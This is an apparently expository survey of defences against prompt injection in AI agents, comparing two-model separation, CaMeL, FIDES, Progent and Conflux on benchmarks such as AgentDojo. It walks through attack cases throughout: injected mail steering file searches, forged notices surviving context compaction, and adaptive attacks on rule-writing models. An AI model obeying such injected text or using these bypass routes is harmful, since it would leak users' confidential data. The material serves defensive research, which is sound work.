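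An assistant built this way can't follow an argument across documents or detect contradictions between them unless the developer foresaw the question and defined a category for it. It also can't pass a free-text summary to the second step if a model with tools would read it, because the summary might contain the injected text.

### Removing the user's text

Context minimisation is used when the user is the untrusted party. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's assistant for a quote and add text meant to get a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query. The software then removes the customer's words from the prompt, and the model writes its answer from the query results alone. The developer decides in advance what the software removes and when.

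The customer's text can still influence the query. In another case study by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an assistant answers a patient's question by displaying only relevant passages from a medicine leaflet, but a user could get it to leave out a warning. The assistant also becomes less responsive, because it can't adapt its answer to details in the question that the query omits.

Willison found this pattern slightly confusing. As he understands it, it works if the query results can't include the customer's original text. It also doesn't protect against other people's text in the database. In the mail assistant, where the employee is trusted and Dana isn't, it would remove the employee's words rather than Dana's.

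### The mail assistant with a fixed plan

The employee's request was, "Read today's mail from Dana and send her the file she asks for." Using only this sentence and the developer's text, the model could write the following plan:

```text
1. read_inbox(sender = "Dana", date = "today")
2. search_files(terms = ____)
3. send_mail(to = ____, text = ____, attachment = ____)
```

The software locks the plan, so the assistant makes these three calls once each, in this order. Dana's mail then enters the prompt, and the model fills in the blanks. Text injected through the mail can't make the assistant delete messages or send a second one, but it can influence every blank, including the search terms, the attachment and the address. The assistant might therefore follow its plan and still send the payroll to a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same gap in their email example, where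 a planned reply could carry extra confidential data in a form the user can't see.

A better plan leaves fewer blanks for Dana's mail to fill. The employee said "send her", so the software can take Dana's address from the company's contact list before anyone opens her mail. The developer can supply a standard covering sentence and limit the search to documents about Dana's company. But nobody can set the search terms in advance, because only Dana's mail identifies the file she wants.

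In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sort such requests by how much they leave open. "Send Dana the 2026 contract" is fully specified, because it gives the action and its details. The original request is parameter-open, because the employee names the action but the agent must get a detail from the mail. "Do what Dana's mail asks" is action-open, because the agent must get even the action from the mail. The researchers found action-open requests the most exposed to attack. They also note that people usually leave something open, because they use agents partly to avoid the details.

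A plan may need some flexibility even when the action is clear. If the employee asks the assistant to tell regular collaborators about a holiday, the plan can't list the recipients in advance, but it can contain a rule for finding them, such as the people in the most recent meetings and messages. The rule affects security because a stranger who sends many messages could get onto a list based on incoming mail, but not onto one based on whom the employee writes to.

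### The mail assistant with two models

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can propose tool calls, but it never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. A controller between them, which is an ordinary program, runs the tools and stores their results under names such as `$VAR1`. NCC Group recommends a similar division and notes that both roles can use the same underlying model, as long as the software gives each role different capabilities.

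The request about Dana then proceeds as follows:

1. The privileged model proposes reading today's mail from Dana. The controller fetches the mail, stores it as `$VAR1` and reports only that it has done so.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model which file `$VAR1` requests. The controller inserts the mail into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model proposes a file search for `$VAR2`. The controller inserts the actual words, runs the search and stores the best match as `$VAR3`.
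4. The privileged model proposes sending `$VAR3` to Dana's address from the contact list, with a covering sentence of its own. The controller attaches the file and sends the message.

The privileged model handles `$VAR2` only as a name. Even if injected text completely takes over the quarantined model, it can change only the words in the search field. With a fixed plan, by contrast, one model reads Dana's mail and fills in every blank.

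| Choice | Original loop | Fixed plan with blanks | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and their order | Open to Dana's mail | Fixed | Closed to Dana's mail |
| Recipient | Open | Open, unless the plan names her address | Closed, if the address comes from the contact list |
| Covering text | Open | Open, unless the plan supplies it | Closed, if the privileged model writes it |
| File | Open | Open | Open |

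The last row is the same for every design. If the quarantined model returns "payroll", the controller will search for the payroll and send it to Dana, even though every component worked as intended. Willison later acknowledged that Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* identified a potential flaw in his proposal. To prevent this, the software has to track where each variable's value came from and who may receive it, as well as the variable's name.

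The quarantined model can cause more harm if the developer also gives it confidential data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a version in which it drafts the reply to an outsider. Its prompt then contains both the injected text and the private information, so the draft could conceal private data or include another injection aimed at the recipient's assistant. The privileged model would send the draft without reading it. Showing the draft only to the employee is safer, although Willison warns that persuasive text might still lead a user to copy private data to another site.

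The privileged model may read the quarantined model's answer only if that answer must be one of a few fixed values, so that the controller can check it before passing it on. For example, the quarantined model could answer yes or no to whether Dana's mail contains a request for a file, and the privileged model could skip the search if the answer is no. NCC Group insists that ordinary code should do the checking, because another language model would also be open to injection.

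C1, a software vendor, relaxes the separation further. Its quarantined agents summarise free text, and its privileged agents read the summaries. Summarising provides no firm boundary, but C1 also restricts its privileged agents to filling in blanks within a fixed framework, which probably provides most of the protection.

The separation is easy to break by accident. Suppose the employee asks for a summary of Dana's mail and then types another request. If the software includes the whole conversation in the next prompt, the privileged model will read the summary. NCC Group recommends replacing the summary with a placeholder in the conversation history. One such mistake can leave the product about as exposed as if it had only one model. Willison worried that developers would make these mistakes as they added features, and he called his own solution "pretty bad" because it was complex and made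 the experience worse for users.

### What if a document contains instructions the agent needs?

All these designs assume that the user gives the instructions and that documents only supply information. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) object in *AgentDyn* that real tasks often don't separate the two. A checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, and an agent that ignores it can't complete the purchase. The same words can also deserve different treatment depending on where they appear, since a notice in a shop's own interface is generally more reliable than one in a customer's review.

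Li and colleagues argue that existing tests hide this problem. In AgentDojo, only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. In a typical task, the agent pays a bill stored in a file, and it can plan every step before opening the file. A design that never departs from its first plan can therefore look both safe and useful. They wrote 60 tasks that each require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Because they chose these features deliberately, the tasks show that the difficulty is realistic but not how often users would encounter it.

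Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they depend on current language models. They propose starting with application-specific agents, which do a limited set of tasks and can combine several patterns. This doesn't solve the problem for general-purpose agents, but many companies may not need them. For email and calendar work, the researchers consider it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted data. This applies to sending customers the files they request, even though the choice of file isn't fixed in advance.

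Developers can also allow for instructions they anticipate. A quarantined model could read the checkout page and report one of four states: ready to pay, login needed, out of stock, or something else. The controller would check that the answer is on the list, and the privileged model would then continue. NCC Group says that such lists may even include suggested function calls. A hostile page could still make the quarantined model choose the wrong option, so the list should contain only steps that would do little harm if taken at the wrong moment. Logging in to the shop the user named is probably acceptable, but paying should require the user's confirmation.

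Coding agents are harder to restrict because they rely on other people's documentation, much of which consists of instructions. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose, a quarantined model reduces the documentation to a strictly formatted list of functions, whose names might be limited to 30 characters. The coding agent loses the explanations and examples. Willison doubts that even this is safe, because a short name can still contain a misleading instruction. A developer can check both possible values of a yes-or-no answer, but not all of the roughly 10⁴⁷ possible 30-character names made from lower-case letters, digits and underscores.

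An action-open request such as "Do what Dana's mail asks" doesn't fit any of the five patterns, because the employee has left the choice of action to Dana. The assistant can still help by listing Dana's requests for the employee without acting on them. The employee can then choose one and type "Send Dana the 2026 contract", which gives the assistant a fully specified request from someone with the authority to make it.

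## How can software control where untrusted data goes?

Even with two models, Dana's mail can lead the assistant to send her the payroll. To address this, information-flow control labels data by origin and sensitivity and enforces rules on where that data may go.

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") adds such labels to the two-model design. Google DeepMind's *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* describes it with an example that Willison (2025) retells in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model extracts the document's name and Bob's address from meeting notes. Without labels, anyone who can alter the notes can supply another address, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the change.

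### How CaMeL runs a request

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program before anyone opens the outside data. It uses a restricted form of Python, partly because language models already write Python well. For the request about Dana, the program might look like this:

```python
mail    = read_inbox(sender="Dana", date="today")
title   = ask_quarantined("Which file does this mail request?", mail)
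file    = search_files(terms=title)
address = find_contact("Dana")
send_mail(to=address, text="Here is the file.", attachment=file)
```

The second line passes the mail to the quarantined model, which returns a file title. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the interpreter also attaches a capability to every value, recording the value's sources and who may read it. The title's sources include Dana's mail, because the quarantined model derived the title from it.

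Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a Python function that checks the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. Text in Dana's mail can change the title, but it can't change the program or remove the record that the title came from her mail.

The design may also improve privacy. Extracting a title is easier than planning, so a small model on the employee's computer could do it while a larger model plans in the cloud. The cloud provider would then see the employee's request but not Dana's mail.

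### The labelling rule

Labels usually describe data's integrity, meaning whether an outsider could have influenced it, and its confidentiality, meaning who may read it. A result takes the combined, most restrictive labels of its inputs, and a tool call runs only if the labels of its arguments satisfy the tool's policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) credits this idea to work by Denning in 1976, among others.

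Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the combination of two labels with the symbol ⊔. For integrity, trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted. For confidentiality, the label can be the set of permitted readers, and combining two labels keeps only the people in both sets:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}.

A model's output normally takes the combined label of its whole prompt, because the software can't reliably determine which parts influenced the answer.

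Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for tools. The integrity policy permits a consequential call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy permits a call that sends data only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data. For a message with recipients *R* and permitted readers *S*, this condition is *R* ⊆ *S*.

The confidentiality policy doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits what an injection can disclose. The integrity policy alone would let the employee send confidential data to anyone, on the assumption that a call based only on trusted text is deliberate. Enforcing both policies gives the strongest protection but means refusing more calls.

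### The mail assistant with labels

Suppose a colleague wrote the 2026 contract, and the company has recorded that Dana may read it. The values in the program then have these labels:

| Value | Source | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's address | Company contact list | Trusted | Employee, colleagues, Dana |
| File title | Quarantined model, from Dana's mail | Untrusted | Employee, Dana |
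| Contract in the file store | Colleague | Trusted | Employee, colleagues, Dana |
| Contract as the search result | File store and title | Untrusted | Employee, Dana |

The contract becomes untrusted when the search returns it, even though nobody has changed its text, because Dana's mail determined which file the search returned. Only people who may read both the contract and the title may read the search result.

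If the sending tool required every argument to be trusted, the interpreter would refuse the call. It would refuse every other version of this request too, since the title always comes from Dana's mail. Costa and colleagues allow a finer rule, in which the call and the recipient must be trusted but the content may depend on outside text. The company could write this policy for its sending tool:

- Refuse the call unless the recipient's address is trusted.
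- Allow it if the recipient is a permitted reader of the text and the attachment.
- Otherwise, ask the employee if the employee has the right to share the file, and refuse if not.

The same program can then end in three ways, depending on which title the quarantined model returns.

| File found | Permitted readers after the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 contract | Employee, Dana | Allowed |
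| Payroll, which the employee may open but not share | Employee | Blocked |
| Draft quote, which the employee wrote | Employee | Needs the employee's approval |

The payroll and the draft have the same label after the search, so the policy must also check the right to share each file, which the software would have to get from the file store. Approval makes Dana a permitted reader of the draft for this one message.

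The example also works only if someone has recorded that Dana may read the contract. File stores usually list a company's own staff, but probably few list customers. Without such records, the assistant would have to ask about every file, even harmless ones.

### How does FIDES keep the ordinary loop?

Writing a complete program in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues describe, lets a planning model choose one tool call at a time, as in an ordinary agent loop. The conversation has its own label, and if a tool returns data that would make this label more restrictive, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

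FIDES hides untrusted content from the planner but leaves trusted fields visible. If the company's mail server can verify senders, the planner might see who sent a message and when, but see variable names instead of the subject and body. It can pass those variables to another tool or query a quarantined model about them. It can also open a variable, but this adds the text to the conversation and makes the conversation untrusted, so the integrity policy blocks later consequential calls.

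FIDES can also include the type of an answer in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, a choice from a list of *n* items carries at most log₂ *n* bits, and free text has no fixed limit. A policy can therefore let the planner act on an untrusted yes-or-no answer but not on untrusted free text.

For example, a user might ask the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model reports whether there is a request, and the planner reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. An outsider can still cause an unwanted meeting but can't turn the task into a payment. Costa and colleagues didn't include strictly enforced answer types in the version they tested because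 most tasks in the benchmark didn't need them.

### Progent's rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts tool calls instead of labelling data. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. The software applies the forbidding rules first and refuses any call that no rule allows.

A language model drafts the rules from the user's request before it sees outside text. For the request about Dana, they might allow reading today's mail from her, searching the files and sending mail to her address. As the agent learns more, the model proposes changes. If A(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ is a narrowing when

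A(*P*′) ⊆ A(*P*).

A solver, a program that can prove such relations between rules, checks each proposal. The software applies narrowings automatically and sends any other change, called an expansion, to an approver. The builder can set the approver to ask a person, refuse everything, accept everything or follow rules for particular tools. An injected email may lead the model to propose a new recipient, but the change doesn't take effect on its own unless the builder has chosen automatic approval.

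This makes Progent more suitable than a fixed program for action-open requests such as "Do what Dana's mail asks". Shi and colleagues' main example is an emailed to-do list. The agent starts with permission to find that email and nothing else, and an approver then decides whether it may use the extra tools the list requires.

However, Progent doesn't record where the search terms came from. If Dana's mail leads the agent to the payroll, the rule about her address still allows the agent to send it to her. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. The company can add a fixed rule against attaching anything from the payroll folder, and neither the model nor the mail can override it. But somebody has to foresee the danger, and the rule may miss a copy in another folder. In a system with labels, the restriction on who can read the data would also apply to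 the copy, provided the software made the copy and kept the label.

### What if everyone who influenced an action must have permission?

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, use people as labels. Each action carries the set of principals whose information influenced it, where a principal is a user or another agent that can write information. Conflux permits an action only if the organisation's existing access-control system would permit it for every one of them. In symbols, if *X* is that set and Perm(*u*) contains the actions that principal *u* may perform, the agent may perform only

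⋂ Perm(*u*), for all *u* in *X*.

Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record using a report that Ben wrote. The agent may do it only if both Ava and Ben are allowed to update that record. Each additional principal can only remove permissions. If the software can't identify who wrote something, it blocks the action.

This is a more exact form of the privilege-dropping rule that David C relays, and like that rule, it can let an outsider's document block harmless work. For example, Ava is normally allowed to create a calendar event, but the agent can't create one for her after reading a document from someone who lacks that permission. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the work so that the agent creates the event first or reads the document in a separate branch. Reordering can't help when a single action needs both people's information and only one of them has permission.

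If the mail assistant tried to update a customer record based on Dana's mail, Conflux would block it, because Dana has no permissions in the company's systems. It is less clear whether Conflux would let the assistant send her a file. The proof behind Conflux does not cover messages, which depend on separate checks of who may see the data and who has consented. The researchers have specified a way for the employee to delegate a single action to Dana, but the running system lacks it. Their available benchmark runs involved only reading, so they provide no evidence about how well Conflux controls actions.

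| System | What it labels or restricts | Who writes the policy | If Dana's mail names the payroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Sources and permitted readers of each value | Developer or company, with a function for each tool | Blocked, if the function checks the readers |
| FIDES | Integrity and permitted readers of each value and of the conversation | Developer, with general policies that several tools can share | Blocked by the confidentiality policy |
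| Progent | Tools and their arguments | A language model, plus fixed rules from the company, developer or user | Allowed, unless a fixed rule forbids it |
| Conflux | People whose information influenced the action | Whoever manages the organisation's existing permissions | Depends on the separate checks for messages |

### Who gets the policy right?

All four systems enforce a policy exactly, even if it is a bad one, so the choice of policy matters. Two published examples for email tools set different rules for the recipient. In Willison's account of CaMeL, the recipient must be trusted, and the software can ask the user about an unknown address. An example policy in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) requires a trusted subject and body but accepts a recipient taken from an untrusted email. The second policy may be good enough for a routine reminder, where a wrong address discloses little, but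 it would be a poor rule for confidential attachments.

DeepMind's paper lists the work of writing and maintaining policies among CaMeL's limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is very uneasy about any design that expects end users to think about policies. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for the security company SentinelAI, warn that a large company with hundreds of tools would need hundreds of policy functions, which could easily duplicate or contradict one another. They recommend a central rule language with reusable parts, such as "share only within the company".

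Progent and Conflux reduce this work, but both carry risks. A model drafting Progent's rules may make them too broad, though organisations can require a person to review them. Conflux relies on permissions that administrators wrote for people. If a company lets all its staff edit customer records because it trusts them to be careful, Conflux will let any employee's text influence an agent's edits to those records.

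The labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it more widely. They mention that a company might relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no injected text, but warn against relying too much on such checks. The system would then treat any injection the classifier missed as trusted text.

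Another limitation is that CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step because an earlier approval is missing. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and examines every path through them. In one example, a security team's agent must get approval before it cuts a computer off from the network. If a path lacks the approval, CaMeLoT returns that path to the privileged model, which can repair the program. CaMeLoT can also check requirements for a whole task, such as closing every ticket the agent opens, but it sometimes rejects a safe program because it checks loop counts that could never occur.

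### Can permitted text still be false?

A label records where text came from and who may read it, but not whether it is true. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of three emails to be sent to a coworker. One of the emails could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The right tool would still send it to the right person without violating any policy, and the coworker would conclude that there was no news.

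A company could require the message text to be trusted as well, but the assistant could then never forward a summary of outside mail. Tallam and Miller note that a summary may also contain an injected instruction that its human reader might follow. They suggest scanning the agent's answers for suspicious content. This could catch crude cases, but it is another filter that attackers can adapt to.

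The mail assistant's most likely error of this kind looks ordinary. If Dana is allowed to read both the 2025 and 2026 contracts, an altered email can make the assistant send the 2025 contract when Dana needs the 2026 one. The disclosure itself is harmless, but Dana may act on outdated terms.

### Leaks through the program's behaviour

Outsiders can also learn confidential information from what a program does. Suppose the assistant sends Dana a standard reminder only if a confidential file lists her company as a late payer. The reminder's text contains nothing secret and Dana is allowed to read it, but receiving it reveals that her company is on the list. Each such decision discloses at most one bit, but twenty of them can distinguish about a million (2²⁰) possible values, which is enough to identify a salary. The number of requests a program makes, or whether it stops with an error, can also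 reveal information.

FIDES does not prevent these indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues chose to track only direct flows, because full protection would essentially bar an agent from using any tool with publicly visible effects after it had read something confidential.

In CaMeL's strict mode, when a program bases a decision on labelled data, the actions that depend on that decision also take the label. The reminder would therefore take the label of the confidential file, and the policy could refuse to send it to Dana. Tallam and Miller claim that CaMeL leaves out such side channels, but *PolicySniff* (2026) reports that DeepMind's paper analyses several of them. *PolicySniff* also reports that strict mode addresses DeepMind's examples of conditional requests and errors, and that the interpreter gives programs no access to the clock used in the timing example. Some of Tallam and Miller's further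 precautions still seem sensible, such as limiting how many times a loop can run when the count depends on confidential data.

Leaks below the level of the program are harder to control. *PolicySniff* studies an observer who runs their own work on the same graphics processor as the model and measures how that work performs to infer which policy the model is using. An interpreter that checks tool calls can't stop this, because the observer doesn't need to see any call.

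### Where do labels get lost?

A label protects data only while the software keeps it attached, and it can be lost when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines agents that each run CaMeL separately. The first agent may insert a value from Dana's mail into the instruction it writes for the second, whose privileged model treats the whole instruction as trusted. The paper's proposed interpreter prevents this by refusing to send another agent any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It also passes the labels on with the data so that each agent can apply the same policies.

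A long conversation creates a similar problem within one agent. When the text approaches the model's input limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier part and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Under the labelling rule, the summary should take the combined label of everything it covers, so one untrusted email would make the whole summary untrusted.

Some widely used agents do almost the opposite. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, in which software replaces earlier conversation with a summary, in two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each time, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user, so anything it repeated from an outsider's text appeared to come from the user.

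This matters for systems like Progent, which derive permissions from the user's message. Progent normally does this once per session, but with the original rules the agent completed only 12% of later tasks. Fei and colleagues therefore changed it to write new rules for each request, which raised completion to 68%. Their results apply to this modified Progent, and they did not test the labels in CaMeL or FIDES.

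In one example, a user asks how much they spent in March, and the agent reads a bank transaction containing an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the question doesn't call for one. After the conversation is compacted, the summary lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the next set of rules allows a transfer to the attacker's account.

The most capable models often marked injected instructions when they wrote summaries, but they rarely marked false data. In another test, the user had already named a payee, and an attacker's notice stated a different account number as fact. When the user later asked to pay the rent, rules based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one rule-writing setup and 59% with another, while rules based on the user's own words never allowed it.

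Better summaries would not solve this, and Fei and colleagues prove why. Let *p*(real) be the probability that a system allows a payment to an account from a genuine notice, and *p*(forged) the probability for a forged one. If the system sees only text, without a record of who wrote which part, then

*p*(real) − *p*(forged) ≤ *d*,

where *d* measures how distinguishable the two kinds of text are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. If an attacker imitates genuine notices perfectly, the system must accept both kinds equally often. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt use a similar argument to show that no defence can guarantee correct permissions from the text alone, since an authorised colleague and an attacker can write exactly the same words.

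The repair by Fei and colleagues keeps the user's words separate from the summary. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies the message unchanged through every compaction. The agent still works from the summary, but the model that writes the rules receives only the tagged messages. The software also checks that the list of messages is complete and in order, so an attacker can't replay an old request or hide a cancellation. If any check fails, the software blocks all tool calls.

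When the researchers repeated 40 attacked test sessions with this repair, none of the attacker's actions succeeded. An attacker who can tamper with the stored messages may still stop the agent from working. The tags also can't verify a detail that the user leaves to someone else's document, such as which file the employee means by "the file she asks for". To verify that detail, the software would also have to authenticate Dana's mail and then check that she is allowed to read the file it names.

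## How well do secure designs work, and what do they cost?

Researchers measure both how many attacks a secure design stops and how much useful work it still allows, because an agent that refuses every tool call can't leak anything but is useless. Most of them use AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks also used to test filters and trained models.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

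AgentDojo pairs user tasks (ordinary requests) with injection tasks (an attacker's goals). For each pair, it puts injected text into data that the agent will read while working on the user's request. One function then checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes one such run. The user asks for a summary of a day's appointments, and one event's description contains text meant to make the agent email a security code to an outsider. The agent summarises the appointments and ignores that text, so AgentDojo records a completed task and a failed attack.

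Researchers report three measures:

- Tasks completed without attack: the share of user tasks that the agent finishes when nobody has planted any text.
- Tasks completed under attack: the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the user's goal despite the planted text.
- Attack success rate: the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

By the count that Narisetty and colleagues give, the benchmark has 97 user tasks and 629 pairs.

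AgentDojo's automatic checks can be wrong. Costa and colleagues inspected the attacks it had counted as successful and found that the policy had blocked some of them. They excluded these, along with attacks that had only sent a message the policy allows or changed the text of an answer. For FIDES with its policy switched on, the count fell from three to zero. No attack got a forbidden action past the policy, but outside text may still have distorted an answer.

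### Results for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent

The table compares each system with an undefended agent that uses the same model. The FIDES figures are averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The CaMeL figures come from its developers, as cited by Narisetty and colleagues.

| System and model | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
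| CaMeL, o3 | – | 77%, against 84% undefended | None within its threat model | 2.82 times the input tokens, 2.73 times the output tokens |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 50%, against 84% | 50%, against 72% | 0, against 152 | – |
| Progent, GPT-4o | About the same as undefended | About the same as undefended | 1.0%, against 39.9% | – |

These results can't be used to rank the three systems, because the researchers used different models, policies and test settings. For example, Progent's developers simulated a careless user who approves every expansion of the agent's permissions.

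Even with its policy switched off, FIDES cut successful attacks from 152 to 21 by hiding outside text in variables. The remaining 21 were possible because the planner could still open a variable. Costa and colleagues say in their introduction that hiding and revealing data lowers usefulness by only 6.3% when the policy is off, but their table for GPT-4o shows a drop from 84% to 61%. Applying the policy to an ordinary agent lowered usefulness even more, to 42% of tasks completed.

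With Progent, Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6% of the changes to the rules were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed, and hand-written rules stopped them all.

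Progent also helped models that already resist injection. With Claude Sonnet 4, it cut the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. Builders can combine a model trained to resist injection with rules enforced outside the model, since each stops some attacks that the other would let through.

### Isolation and structured messages in OpenClaw

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tests a simple form of the two-model design on OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a public competition whose entrants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated mail assistant. Cheng and Tsao kept the successful entries from the first phase and had 22,899 texts after removing duplicates.

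They tried all of these attacks on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini with no added defence, and 649 (2.83%) succeeded. They then tested the defences on only those 649, which is why the baseline success rate is 100%.

The defence has two parts, which the researchers also tested separately. The first, isolation, uses two agents. A reader agent sees the mail but can only store a summary, and an actor agent can send mail but sees only that summary. The second, structured messages, requires the agent to write its summary in fixed fields for the sender, subject, content and action items.

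| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 | 100% |
| Structured messages alone | 92 | 14.18% |
| Isolation alone | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

Structured messages alone were least effective against attacks seeking confidential budget figures, 28.3% of which succeeded. A single agent still read the hostile mail and had access to the sending tool, so it could act on an instruction placed in a free-text field. Isolation stopped all of these attacks.

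The evidence that isolation works much better than structure is strong, but the benefit of combining them is less certain. If isolation alone lets through 2 attacks in 649 on average, another run of 649 would have no successes about 13% of the time by chance. Some of the injected content reached the actor in 63.7% of the summaries, though the actor never carried out the attack.

Cheng and Tsao don't report how many ordinary tasks their agents completed. The user asked the agents to summarise mail or answer questions about it, which doesn't require sending any. The study therefore can't show how well the design would handle the request about Dana, where the actor has to send a file that an outsider's mail identifies.

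### Why zero successes is not a guarantee

Even if the 649 attacks were a random sample of everything an attacker might send, which is a generous assumption, zero successes would be compatible with a real risk. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)⁶⁴⁹, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below about 0.46%. At a rate of 0.46%, an attacker would have about a 37% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

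The attacks also weren't a random sample, because the competition's entrants wrote them for an assistant that read the mail and sent messages itself. They had no reason to write text that would survive being summarised and then persuade a second agent. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that they didn't test attacks designed for their defence.

Their selection also left out the 22,250 texts that had failed against the single agent. The researchers estimate that isolation alone would let through only 0.009% of the full set, assuming all of those texts would fail again. That assumption is reasonable for most of them, but nobody has tested it.

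### What happens when the attacker knows the design?

Narisetty and colleagues call any design that enforces rules outside the model an "out-of-band defence". They warn that developers have mostly tested these defences on fixed attacks, as they did with the filters and trained models that later failed against adaptive attacks.

The team began to fill this gap by attacking Progent with knowledge of how it works. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They tested eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups and ran the study three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the rules, because outside text can influence that model but not the software that enforces the rules.

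| Test | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, fixed attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, fixed attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the fixed one, but it may have been weak. The researchers suspect that disguising the text for the rule-writing model also made it less persuasive to the agent. No attack on the office tasks succeeded even without a defence, so the security result depends only on the banking and messaging tasks. Shi and colleagues had also tried adaptive attacks on Progent, using GPT-4o, and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%.

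This is encouraging, but the team didn't try an automated search for better attacks or an attack that uses only permitted tools. The second omission is more worrying, because Progent lets the mail assistant send the payroll to Dana unless a fixed rule forbids it. The study is preliminary and comes from LaunchSafe, whose own security tools rely on this kind of defence. The team left CaMeL for later work.

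Progent also had larger drawbacks than in its developers' tests. It needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model had to write the rules and update them after tool calls. The agent completed as many banking tasks as before, but its score on messaging tasks fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. The small model may have written poor rules, which would explain part of the difference from the results with GPT-4o.

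### Letting a short hint through

In a strict two-model design, the agent that acts never reads outside text, which is a problem when a coding agent has to fix a bug described in a stranger's report. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which an Explore Agent reads everything but can't act, and a Safe Agent acts but can't read the report. Before each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters, or 200 in the AgentDojo tests. A detector, also a language model, checks each hint first.

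| Test and model | Design | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing 232 software bugs, GPT-5.2 | Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| | Two agents, no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| | CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| | Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

CaMeL kept only half of the undefended agent's usefulness here, a much larger loss than its developers reported with o3. To save computing time, Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL 3 attempts at each plan instead of the usual 10, but CaMeL's developers had also reported only about 35% with this model. CaMeL's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the model, which must be able to write a correct program before seeing the data.

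Twin Agent's average also hides a large drop in its score on messaging tasks, from 90.5% to 66.7%, while its scores on travel and banking tasks rose. On the software bugs, it cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent.

The design's security relies on short injections rarely working on strong models. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving the attacker knowledge of the design. The attacker could always make the Explore Agent forward a prepared hint, and the Safe Agent then carried out the harmful action in 11 of the 232 cases (4.7%). Longer hints let the agent complete more tasks but made attacks more likely to succeed. The researchers offer no formal guarantee.

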